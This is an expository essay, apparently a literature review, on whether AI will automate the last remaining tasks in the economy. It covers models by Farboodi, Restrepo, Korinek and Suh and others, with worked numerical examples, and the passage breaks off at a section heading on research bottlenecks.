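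Scarcity can also lead to automation without anyone directing research at the scarce task. The model in *Data-Driven Automation*, by the MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, has no research budget. Whenever a person or a machine completes a unit of a task, the work leaves behind data on how to do it. A machine's productivity at task i is

fᵢ × Dᵢ^η,

where Dᵢ is the data so far, fᵢ measures how useful data are for that task, and η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 0.2, the value in most of the paper's simulations, twice as much data makes a machine about 15% more productive.

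If σ is at most 1/η, machines eventually do every task. If σ is higher and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are, people keep some tasks permanently. Because η is below 1, 1/η is above 1, so automation always finishes when tasks are complements (σ below 1). At η = 0.2, automation stops short only if σ is above 5.

When tasks are complements, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose automation stopped at a certain task. Machines would keep improving at the tasks they already did, and Baumol's cost disease would make machine time ever cheaper relative to labour. Meanwhile, the people doing the remaining tasks would keep producing data, so a machine's potential productivity at those tasks would grow without limit. Eventually a machine would be cheaper than a person at the next task, which contradicts the assumption that automation had stopped.

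When tasks are close substitutes, producers use machines on the tasks that machines already do best. This generates more data on those tasks and widens the productivity gap between them and the rest. Suppose machines do both design and wiring but are 100 times as productive at design. By the model's formula, wiring gets ten times as much machine time as design when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, but only a hundredth as much when σ is 2. Automation can therefore halt in this model, but only when people can easily replace the unautomated tasks with something else, so a halt would do the economy relatively little harm.

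The result for complements depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that machines can become arbitrarily good at any task with enough data, that the data cost nothing to collect, and that everyone shares the data. It also assumes that developing a machine has no fixed cost, so we can't use it to determine whether a developer would find the last tasks worth the investment.

Farboodi and colleagues consider tasks that machines can't do at all until they have a minimum amount of data. That minimum can be very large. At η = 0.2, doubling a task's threshold multiplies the data it needs by 32. People would eventually produce enough data by doing the work, if somebody recorded it. Rather than wait, some AI companies now hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data directly. This is a form of directed innovation, and the model leaves out its cost.

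### A very long tail

Automation in this model can take an extremely long time to finish. With a fixed number of machines, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η)),

where t is time. At η = 0.2 the exponent is −0.25, so the human share halves each time the total time elapsed grows 16-fold. Suppose people still do 20% of tasks after 10 years and the formula already applies. They would do 10% after 160 years and 5% after 2,560. At η = 0.5, they would reach 10% after 20 years and 5% after 40. By comparison, at the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimated, each halving takes about 40 years.

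This slowdown is hard to predict from early progress. At first, machines rely mainly on data that existed before automation began, and they take over tasks at a roughly steady pace. In one of the paper's simulations, the slowdown becomes obvious only when machines do about 95% of tasks. People still do the rest because, at the going price of computing, they cost less than machines that could do the same work.

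The slow tail is weaker evidence for a long delay than it looks. Its length is very sensitive to η, which the paper doesn't estimate. Farboodi and colleagues justify the fixed number of machines as an approximation for the shorter run, when supply chains limit the growth of computing power, but a tail lasting centuries is a long-run result. When they let the economy build more machines, automation finishes and output becomes infinite within a finite time. But the proof of this result assumes that all tasks are alike, so it leaves out the differences that make some tasks harder to automate than others.

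In the model, automation can also finish without wages rising indefinitely. Pay rises at first and then levels off because displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. Similarly, if all the designers in the two-task example retrained as electricians, there would be two units of wiring, and spending on it would be 5.6 times the starting level instead of 3.3. Each electrician would earn 2.8 times as much as before instead of 3.3, so a wiring machine would save less per worker, but there would be twice as many workers to replace.

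### Where the market puts its machines

Data from one task can also help with another, which affects both how automation proceeds and where it ends up. Farboodi and colleagues describe an economy with a data-rich core, such as software, where data from each task helps a great deal with other core tasks but very little with the rest of the economy. As the core improves, machines become more valuable there, and producers have less reason to use them elsewhere. Stronger links within the core can therefore delay automation outside it.

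The paper's own formula, though, implies that the core has this effect only if σ is above 1. Suppose machines become ten times as productive in the core. If σ = 2, the productivity they need to be worth using in the rest of the economy rises to about 3.2 times its previous level. If σ = 0.5, it falls to a tenth of its previous level, because the core's output becomes so cheap that extra machines add little to it. Recent investment in software is not enough to show whether the rest of the economy will be neglected. Weak links from the core to other tasks cause delay at any value of σ, because they give machines less to learn from.

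Even a little sharing of data rules out a permanent halt, as long as data from every task can reach every other task with at least some minimum strength, either directly or through a limited number of intermediate tasks. Under this condition, machines eventually do everything, even when tasks are close substitutes. For example, data on drafting contracts might help with negotiation, and data on negotiation might help with sales.

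The condition fails if even one group of tasks gains nothing from what is learned on the others. The evidence on how far learning transfers is mixed. Farboodi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models trained on one classification task improved at similar ones, with less consistent results for different kinds of task. In their simulations with a fixed number of machines, sharing data gives automation a one-off boost, but progress along the long tail still slows in the same way.

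The paper also compares the market with a planner who wants the most output over time. A producer that uses a machine today creates data that will help others later, but it ignores that benefit because nobody pays it for the data. When σ is below 1/η, the planner initially puts more machines into data-poor tasks than the market does, accepting lower output now to remove the bottleneck sooner. Simulations that include workers suggest this would speed up automation. The market therefore moves in the right direction but too slowly, which would be a reason to subsidise early use of machines in data-poor tasks.

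When σ is above 1/η, the planner instead concentrates even more on data-rich tasks, and automating every task just for completeness would be wasteful.

### The last 10% of a job

At a press event in New York on 5 May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". Fortune (2026) reports that he expected the remaining 10% to expand until it filled people's time and made them about ten times as productive. He credited the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok with the argument.

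If a case takes a lawyer ten hours and AI does nine of them, the lawyer can handle ten cases in the time one used to take, which is where the tenfold figure comes from. Each further step of automation is worth more than the last. Automating the first 5% of the work raises the number of cases per lawyer by about 5%, but going from 90% to 95% doubles it.

A developer benefits from this only if clients bring more cases. Suppose 1,000 lawyers earn £100,000 each and spend a tenth of their time on strategy, so strategy accounts for £10m of their pay. AI then takes over the rest of their work. If clients bring ten times as many cases, all 1,000 lawyers now work full-time on strategy, and a machine that could replace them would save £100m. If clients bring no more cases than before, 100 lawyers are enough. They also work full-time on strategy, but replacing them would still save only £10m.

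Pay for the remaining work can also rise or fall, as Gans shows in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, drawing on work by Autor and Neil Thompson. An accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping is left with the exceptions and the difficult clients, so fewer people are qualified for the job and wages may rise. But if software takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do what remains and wages may fall. Leaving the last task to people would then cost less than it did before automation began.

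Anthropic's staff provide an example of effort moving towards a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Human attention had become the limit, since even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees built tools to make the agents' work easier to follow. Anthropic was studying itself, and its staff are unusually able to build their own tools, so other organisations may react more slowly. The tools also let people follow more work with the same attention, but they don't remove the need for it.

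According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic CEO：AI会让你效率翻倍，但总会取代你的工作*, Amodei thinks AI will at first multiply what junior office workers can do, but will take over their jobs completely, including the last 10% of the work, as automation approaches 100%.

### A higher standard for the last machine

People may do the remaining tasks better once they have more time for them, which makes those tasks harder to automate profitably. This is the central idea of Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay by Imas and a co-author, sets out the mathematics. A worker divides the day equally between n tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the output is proportional to the product of these qualities. If machines take over k of the tasks, the worker can give each remaining task 1/(n − k) of the day instead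 of 1/n.

A worker starts out doing three tasks, each at quality 1. The first machine raises output if its quality is above 0.44, because the worker can spend more time on the other two tasks, which improve from 1 to 1.5. The second machine needs a quality above 0.75. The worker then spends the whole day on the last task and does it at quality 3, so the last machine needs a quality of 3 to keep output the same. In a job with ten tasks, it would need a quality of 10.

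In the model, it can also be profitable to automate several tasks together but not to automate any one of them alone. Suppose output is initially worth £100 a day, the worker costs £80, and each machine costs £260 a day and works at quality 1.5.

| Tasks automated | Value of output | Cost of machines | Wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £0 | £80 | £20 |
| 1 | £337.50 | £260 | £80 | −£2.50 |
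| 2 | £675 | £520 | £80 | £75 |
| 3 | £337.50 | £780 | £0 | −£442.50 |

A firm that tried one machine would lose money and might conclude that automation doesn't pay. Two machines would almost quadruple its profit. Adding the third would sharply reduce profit, because it would replace work of quality 3 with work of quality 1.5. At the same price, the third machine would need a quality of 3.8 to match the profit from two machines, and even if it were free, it would need a quality above 2.6.

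The problem is smaller than these numbers imply, since few people do a task three times as well when they have three times as long. A lawyer may find a better strategy with a second day to think, but a tenth day probably adds little. If extra time soon stops helping, the standard a machine must meet to take over the last task also stops rising.

In the model, a machine as good as the original worker may no longer be good enough, so a developer that tested its product against people doing the old job might overestimate its sales. The model doesn't imply that machines can't reach the higher standard.

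### When the whole wage is at stake

When a firm automates the last task in a job, it no longer needs the worker. Imas gives the example of a $10m investment that automates one task. The firm keeps paying the salary if the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, but saves all of it if this is the only task left. Jobs with few tasks are therefore the most attractive to automate, and Imas thinks people should worry more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than they do. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and the long-haul part of the work is mostly one task.

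Whether this saving outweighs the higher standard depends largely on how much better people do the remaining work when they have more time for it. A truck driver freed from paperwork doesn't drive much better, so a driverless truck has to meet roughly the same standard as before and saves the whole wage. But management consultants may handle clients much better if they no longer have to prepare slides, which would make them harder to replace. So the last stage of automation is more likely to pay in trucking than in consulting, even though AI can already do more of a consultant's work.

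Firms can weaken this incentive, however, by redrawing jobs. Gans describes a hospital where AI reads the scans and one clinician takes on both consultations and oversight of the AI. Similarly, if ten employees each have a tenth of their job left, a firm could give all the remaining work to one of them and save nine salaries without further automation. Automating one more duty would then remove only a tenth of that employee's work, and the firm would have to automate all ten duties to save the last salary.

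The value of automating a step also depends on the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it. Automating a single manual step in the middle of an automated process is therefore worth more than automating an isolated one, because the machine can then run straight through. In the paper's model, the benefit from improving AI rises unevenly, and large gains may come only after its quality passes a threshold. Returns just below that threshold could therefore be poor even if finishing the automation would be valuable.

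*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, reaches a similar result by considering how people learn. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. For example, a lawyer who reads routine contracts may become a better negotiator. Workers will then keep doing some tasks that a machine could take over, and automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more because workers no longer need the practice.

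All of these effects can make it more valuable to finish automating a job than to start. But they apply to one job or workflow at a time, and developers also make investment decisions at that level. The economy may spend nine-tenths of its income on work that people still do, but if that work consists of thousands of unrelated tasks, the market for each may be too small to repay the cost of a machine.

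## Whether every remaining task has to be automated

A task that is too small to repay the cost of a machine holds back growth only if the economy needs more and more of it. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes that the economy needs more and more of every task. Restrepo (2025) drops that assumption in *We Won’t be Missed*. He agrees with the argument about last stages that some work may stay with people for good because automating it never pays, but he finds that the economy grows without limit anyway.

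### The two premises

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. It is a recipe and compute is the ingredient, so an economy can have AGI and still lack the compute to use it widely. For a task ω, let α(ω) be the compute that a machine needs to do one worker's work. If L(ω) people and Q(ω) units of compute are assigned to the task, the amount done is

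X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω).

The first premise is that every task's α eventually becomes finite and settles at some level above zero. The second is that total compute, Q, grows without bound.

The first premise covers physical work, because Restrepo lets Q stand for energy as well as compute and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a task needs. He also applies it to work that seems to need a human touch. People who now say they want a human therapist might accept a system that imitated the best therapists, never tired and had perfect information about its patient. If so, the need for a human touch makes a task expensive to automate but not impossible.

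Restrepo's analysis assumes that someone has already found a recipe for automating each task, whether or not the search was profitable. It therefore leaves out the problem of who pays for the final research and addresses which recipes the economy will use once they all exist.

### Why machines end up doing all bottleneck work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, does too. He calls work supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and, probably, academic economics.

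Bottlenecks in this sense include more than weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the value of an extra unit of task i is proportional to (Y/Yᵢ)^(1/σ). If σ is 2, output can keep growing while task i stays fixed, but the task is still a bottleneck because every hundredfold increase in output makes an extra unit of it ten times as valuable. The task remains a bottleneck at any finite σ, so no work is supplementary under the standard formula. Work can be supplementary only if there is a limit on what people will ever pay for a little more of it.

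The proof that machines take over every bottleneck has three steps.

1. Output must grow without limit. The economy could always divide its compute equally among all tasks, and since there are finitely many tasks and each has a finite cost, output would then grow at least in proportion to compute.
2. If the amount of a bottleneck task has to grow without limit, machines must do some of it, because the number of people is fixed.
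3. If its value grows without limit instead, compare that with what compute earns elsewhere. Once the costs have settled, extra compute never makes a unit of compute more valuable. Sooner or later, a unit moved to the bottleneck adds more than it would have added where it was.

The third step requires the costs to settle. Restrepo's first premise therefore rules out the halt in *Data-Driven Automation*, because that halt depends on machines improving forever at the tasks they already do.

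Restrepo argues that if growth needs two kinds of work, machines will end up doing both, although trade theory might suggest that they would specialise in what they do relatively best and leave the rest to people. If they did, they would produce ever more of one kind of work while the amount of the other stayed fixed, and the extra output would be useless. In trade, too, a partner that is large enough ends up making both goods.

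### An example with two tasks

Suppose output depends on two tasks and equals the amount done of whichever is done less. Each unit of Task 1 takes one unit of compute. Each unit of Task 2 takes either 1,000 units of compute or one worker, and there are 100 workers.

With 100 units of compute, machines do 100 units of task 1, people do 100 units of task 2, and output is 100. One more unit of output then needs 1 unit of compute for the first task and 1,000 for the second. From that point on,

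Y = (Q + 100 × 1,000) / 1,001.

The 100 × 1,000 is the compute that the workers save by doing task 2 themselves.

| Compute | Output | Share of task 2 done by people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 110 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 million | 1,099 | 9% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Output eventually grows almost in proportion to compute, as Restrepo's theorem implies, but only after a long plateau in which compute has to grow a thousandfold, from 100 to 100,000, to double output. If compute doubled every two years, that would take about 20 years, and for most of that time the economy would look stuck on its last task even though both premises held.

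The workers keep their jobs and their pay. Each one's work frees 1,000 units of compute, which can produce just under one unit of output elsewhere, so each earns that amount however rich the economy becomes. Their share of income falls from nearly all of it to 9% and then to 0.1%. Restrepo's title refers to this. He writes that if half of today's workforce stopped working, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy nobody would notice much difference.

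### Last steps that never pay

The example can be extended to live concerts. Each concert is worth half a unit of output to its audience, and replicating a musician takes 1,000 units of compute. The same compute would add almost a whole unit of output if it went to the two essential tasks. Automating a concert would therefore lose about half a unit of output, whether the economy has a million units of compute or a billion. People keep playing the concerts, and growth continues even if the number of musicians does not increase.

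Automation stops before the last tasks here, as the argument about last stages predicts, even though the economy knows how to automate everything. The halt is permanent and does not harm growth, because machines are always more useful elsewhere. Restrepo adds that enough people do the remaining work to keep their wages below the cost of the compute that would replace them.

Supplementary work can still be automated, though. Machines would start giving concerts, for example, if each one took fewer than about 500 units of compute. Customer support and design are on Restrepo's list, yet language models already do some of both. The work most likely to stay human is inessential to growth and would also take a lot of compute to automate.

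A supplementary task can also stop being supplementary. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, point out that people spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. Restrepo's production function does not allow for this shift. If rising incomes made a concert worth more than one unit of output, a concert performed by machines would pay. Which tasks are supplementary therefore depends on the tastes of people far richer than anyone alive, and Restrepo calls his examples only illustrative.

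Thompson and colleagues also doubt that every task can be automated at a finite cost. Spectators watch athletes partly because athletes are human, so no amount of compute would reproduce the work. But they think this hardly affects the result, and propose a weaker definition of AGI in which machines need only be able to do some set of tasks that is enough to sustain growth. Their example is an economy in which any single task is enough. If all other work stopped, output would equal the amount of that task being done. Real economies are surely much less flexible, but under the weaker definition growth still requires a good deal less unprofitable research.

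### Who builds the extra compute?

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. He notes that the world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ at peak today, and he cites an estimate that 10⁵⁴ might be possible in the long run. That leaves plenty of room for growth, but it is an estimate of what physics would allow, and somebody would have to pay for the computers. He puts a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so matching eight billion brains would take at least 8,000 times the world's present compute.

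Whether more compute is worth building depends on how much output it adds. In the two-task example, each of the first 100 units of compute adds one unit of output, but the next adds 1/1,001 of a unit.

In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), households add machines as long as the yearly return exceeds the rate at which machines wear out plus the return people demand for waiting. These two rates are 10% and 4% in the simulations, so a machine must return at least 14% a year.

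If a unit of compute in the example costs one unit of output to build, the first 100 units return 100% a year, so under this rule investors build them all. The 101st returns 0.1%, so nobody builds it. Output stays at 100 and people keep doing task 2, although the task is essential and the recipe for automating it is known. Dropping only the second premise is therefore enough to produce a halt.

The remaining work takes up most of the economy's income here, but scarcity can't raise wages nearly enough to make automating it worthwhile. After paying for compute, the economy has 86 units of output left for its 100 workers, so each can earn at most 0.86. A machine that did one worker's share of task 2 would cost 140 a year.

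Korinek and Suh describe another way in which a shortage of machines can make the last steps worthless. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 1,000 machines, each as productive as a worker at any task it can do, and needs equal amounts of every task. People can then supply a little over 9% of all the work. Once machines can do the other 91%, people can do the rest without holding up production, and automating another task adds nothing to output because it only spreads the same machines across more tasks. Wages fall to what a machine earns, which removes the scarcity of labor that might have attracted developers. The last 9% becomes worth automating only when the economy has built more machines.

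In their "bout of automation" simulation, this state is temporary. Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks and wages collapse, but around the ninth year the economy has built enough machines for labour to become scarce again. Wages then recover, and so does the reward for automating the remaining tasks.

### How firm is the case for bounded compute?

Thompson and colleagues object mainly to the second premise. They argue that if the cost of doing a task with AI falls slowly, the economy could settle at a level where "compute remains bounded". They mention simulations by Svanberg and colleagues, in which people stay cheaper than AI at some visual tasks for decades, as a sign that such barriers matter.

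In the example, automating task 2 would pay only if the price of compute fell about 140-fold or better algorithms cut the compute the task needs from 1,000 units to about 6. Thompson and colleagues reproduce figures in which processors of a given quality got 48% cheaper each year between 1994 and 2004, but only 8% cheaper each year between 2008 and 2013. A 140-fold fall would take less than eight years at the faster rate and 59 years at the slower one. Those data end before the boom in AI chips. The discussants accept that graphics processors kept improving for longer than ordinary processors, but expect the same physical limits to apply eventually.

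Algorithms look more promising. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed 45-fold. Task 2 needs only about a 160-fold improvement. But nobody knows whether progress on text will carry over to task 2, whatever that turns out to be, and algorithms also have theoretical limits. Restrepo's first premise requires them to stop improving at some point. Whether investors keep building compute after that depends on how low costs are when they level off, which the premise does not specify.

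More compute can also become less valuable because it needs something scarce. Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, such as minerals or land, which receives 10% of income. Each extra machine then returns less than the last, until the return falls to 14% and building stops. With their other parameters, and with one unit of the fixed factor, the combined stock of machines and workers could grow from 5.6 to about 118,000 before building stopped, and output would be thousands of times higher. If the fixed factor's share were 30%, building would stop when the stock reached about 21, and output would only triple. The second premise fails in both cases, but with a 10% share it fails so late that Restrepo's conclusions would be a good guide for a very long time.

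Saving also has to keep up with the cost of automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a model from October 2026, one step of automation can finance the next only if the extra saving it generates from non-wage income covers any increase in the cost of going further. That cost needn't rise without limit as full automation approaches, so a programme that has financed itself so far may be able to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that disappointing revenue could end the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, but that alone wouldn't refute the second premise, since investment can resume.

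### An example that has aged badly

Thompson and colleagues argued that some abilities might need enormous amounts of compute. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule and apply it. In August 2025, the best AI scored 16% and the average person 62%, even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. The researchers thought AI might need many more orders of magnitude of compute to outperform people on such tasks.

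That figure is badly out of date. In results released on 4 December 2026, a system built by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the competition's private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen's system ran offline and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

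The winning systems also used very little compute. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard from an open model running for twelve hours on four graphics processors, and attributes the score to many small design choices. These entries were built for the competition, so they aren't strictly comparable with the general models of 2025. General models have improved too. On the harder successor test, ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for about $48,000, and 62.7% at its highest effort for about $26,000. The highest setting cost less because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

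The puzzles turned out to be a case of algorithms replacing compute, which Thompson and colleagues describe in the same comment. Their general point still holds without this example, because puzzles with known answers are easy to improve at and other work may really need vast amounts of compute. But a low score combined with a steeply rising cost is weak evidence that a task needs that much.

### Work that no amount of compute can do

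If any such group exists, physical work is the obvious candidate. Moravec's paradox is that things people find effortless, such as seeing and walking, often take far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses it to argue that people will keep some bottleneck work.

Restrepo allows automation costs to differ between tasks by any finite amount, although Bara writes that Restrepo assumes they are all the same. In the two-task example, the costs differ a thousandfold without changing where the economy ends up. Bara changes the first premise by giving some physical bottlenecks an infinite cost. In a second version, he keeps the costs finite and instead disputes the second premise by letting compute level off.

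In his numerical example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations and an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. The economy starts with 10²² operations a year, growing by about 22% annually, and people supply a billion hours of work. There is enough compute to automate the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92. The ten-million-fold difference in compute therefore delays full automation by about 80 years.

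Those dates are very uncertain because they depend heavily on the example's assumptions. A billion hours is a year's work for only about 500,000 full-time employees, and a workforce a thousand times larger would delay both dates by 35 years. If compute doubled every year instead, the economy with the original workforce could automate the physical task in about 27 years. The example also uses the largest cost difference allowed by the estimates that Bara cites, which go as low as a hundredfold.

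If automating physical work is infinitely costly, people keep doing it permanently. Bara concludes that they keep a fixed share of income, equal to the weight of physical work in production, while the economy continues to grow. But he assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, as Jones and Tonetti's evidence suggests, labour's share rises towards 100% and output hits a ceiling, as in Growiec's model.

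Korinek and Suh's equations give the height of that ceiling. If machines can never do a fraction u of the tasks, and people move into them, output can reach at most

(1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

times what people could produce without machines. For σ = 0.3, that is 72 times if machines can never do 5% of tasks, but less than 6 times if they can never do 30%. A permanent bottleneck therefore stops growth, but a small one may stop it only after the economy has become far richer.

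It is hard to see why the cost should be infinite, though. Bara suggests limits on energy and on a robot's reaction speed, but a human electrician works within both, with a brain that uses little energy and a body made of ordinary materials. The work is therefore physically possible at a finite cost, although a machine that can do it may still be expensive or take a long time to develop. This makes Moravec's paradox better evidence for a long delay than for a halt.

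*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different permanent bottleneck, checking the machines' work. In reply to Restrepo's title, it says that people "will indeed be missed", because somebody must verify what AI produces and accept liability for it. By Restrepo's reasoning, however, verification is one more task, and if machines can do it at a finite cost, its growing value will eventually make automating it worthwhile. The objection succeeds only if humans have to do the verifying. The most convincing reason they would have to is legal or social, since a court can't hold a machine responsible.

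### Is there a hardest task?

Korinek and Suh raise a subtler doubt about the first premise. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that the most compute a task can need and still be automated grows at a steady percentage rate, as it would if computing power followed Moore's law.

In one version of the model, there is no limit to how hard tasks can be. The share left to people falls by a constant percentage each year but never reaches zero. In the other version, there is a hardest task, and automation finishes on a definite date. That date is 20 years away in one simulation and 5 in another, based on the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

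The endless ranking literally satisfies Restrepo's premise, since every task requires a finite amount of compute, but it conflicts with his assumption that the list of tasks is finite. A finite list must contain a task that requires the most compute, and once there is enough compute for that one, machines can do them all. Without such a task, the first step of his proof fails, because the economy can't be sure of making progress by dividing its compute equally among tasks whose requirements have no upper limit.

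In Korinek and Suh's model, growth can continue without automation ever being finished, as long as the unautomated share of tasks keeps shrinking. All tasks in the model are complements, and people never run out of work. When automation is slow enough to be the limiting factor, long-run growth equals the yearly fall in the unautomated share divided by (1 − σ). In the "business as usual" simulation, the share falls by 1% a year and σ is 0.5, so growth is 2%, and wages rise with it. If the share fell by 5% a year, growth would be 10%. But somebody still has to pay for each further step of automation, and the model assumes that they will.

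With a hardest task, the simulated economy grows by 18% a year once automation is complete, and wages collapse before it gets there.

The best reason to expect a hardest task is that human brains are finite. People do every task with a limited amount of computation, so the compute needed to copy a brain in full would be an upper limit on the compute needed to automate any task, even if copying is a wasteful method. New kinds of jobs don't obviously exceed this limit. Korinek and Suh break work down into very small mental steps, and argue that a new job such as writing prompts for AI systems only recombines old steps: deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again.

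That argument does not cover work that machines could do but a society might reserve for humans. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Restrepo would count at least the judges as supplementary, so reserving their work would reduce output only slightly. In Korinek and Suh's model every task is essential, so a reserved task limits output like any other weak link. Commercial courts illustrate the difference. If the number of contracts grows a thousandfold and every court case still needs a human judge, either companies find other ways to settle nearly all their disputes or the wait for a hearing starts to limit how much business they can do.

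## Whether automated research makes the last steps cheap

Someone may automate a leftover task if doing so is cheap enough, even if economic growth doesn't depend on it. Most of the models so far take the cost of developing a machine as given. But AI is taking over more of that development work. If AI did all the research and engineering, the cost of each remaining step might fall so far that even tiny markets would be worth serving.

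In computer vision, for example, engineers and other specialists account for nearly all of the $3.5m that Li and colleagues estimated a system would cost. If AI could do that work for a few thousand dollars, the small bakery could afford its ingredient camera without a supplier first having to find hundreds of similar bakeries to share the cost. Progress in automation would then remove the funding problem, because the more work AI could do, the less it would cost to automate the rest.

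### A falling fixed cost

Suppose the share of tasks worth more than F dollars to automate is $10,000 divided by F, for any F of at least $10,000. At a fixed cost of $10m per task, developers automate 0.1% of tasks. At $100,000 they automate 10%, and at $10,000 they automate all of them.

Now suppose that each task also needs $50,000 of testing and approval, which AI doesn't make any cheaper.

| Cost of research per task | Share automated if research is the only cost | Share automated with testing and approval |
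|---|---|---|
| $10m | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $1m | 1% | 0.95% |
| $100,000 | 10% | 6.7% |
| $10,000 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Nothing | 100% | 20% |

Testing and approval start out as only 0.5% of the total cost, but they leave 80% of tasks unautomated even when research is free.

The tasks that developers never automate are the least valuable ones. In this example, tasks worth ten times as much are a tenth as common, so every tenfold range of values has the same total value. If the most valuable task is worth $10bn, developers capture half of all the value by automating the top 0.1% of tasks. The 80% they never automate account for only about 12% of the value, an average of around $20,000 each.

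Scarcity could change this by making the remaining tasks more valuable. If research were free, a fivefold rise in their value would be enough to make all of them worth automating. The two main replies to the argument about last stages therefore reinforce each other, since automated research lowers the cost of the last steps and scarcity raises their value.

The numbers are invented, but the spread of values in the vision studies was similarly wide.

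### How better AI speeds up AI research

Research costs would fall fastest if AI sped up its own improvement. Better AI can do more AI research, which leads to still better AI. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Suppose AI researchers run on a fixed set of computers and take a year to double the quality of their own software. The same computers can then do research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and every later doubling would fit within four years of the start. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down.

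The dividing line is two because each doubling of quality doubles the research that the computers can do. (Jones and Tonetti's equation for new ideas assumes eight, but in their model each doubling of ideas also makes machines far more than twice as productive.) Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how to apply this test to history using the conventional model. If software quality has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the feedback should be strong enough to overcome rising difficulty.

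Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software probably passes the test, measuring research effort by the number of human researchers. If so, the first AI able to do all AI development might produce dramatically better systems within months, without new computers. However, AI companies also bought far more computing for experiments as they hired those researchers. If the experiments caused much of the progress, adding researchers alone will achieve less.

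Extra researchers also can't replace extra time when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A thousand researchers can't do in one day a series of experiments that takes one researcher a thousand days.

AI could speed up its own progress through hardware too. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements backed by qualitative arguments. The loops that seem most likely to work would probably also be the slowest, since chip factories take years to build.

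*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Advances in one field of research help others, and a richer economy pays for more research in all of them. In the model, growth explodes if the loops together overcome diminishing returns.

Feedback loops can together sustain improvement that one loop alone could not. Suppose that 10% more research effort eventually makes software 8% better, which in turn supplies 8% more research effort. Each round is smaller than the one before, so the improvement dies out. But if the better software also makes the economy richer, and the extra income pays for another 3% more research effort, the original 10% increase leads to a further 11% increase, and each round is larger than the last.

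In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the equations, growth then becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this result as long as machines take over further tasks quickly enough.

Those are large assumptions when the question is whether the last tasks will be automated at all. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, including its hardest or least profitable steps. It is better evidence about what would follow from full automation in one field than about whether anyone will achieve it.

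In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to transform the economy on its own. For example, a new method for robots to rewire old buildings would be worth little until someone built the robots.

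### Bottlenecks inside research

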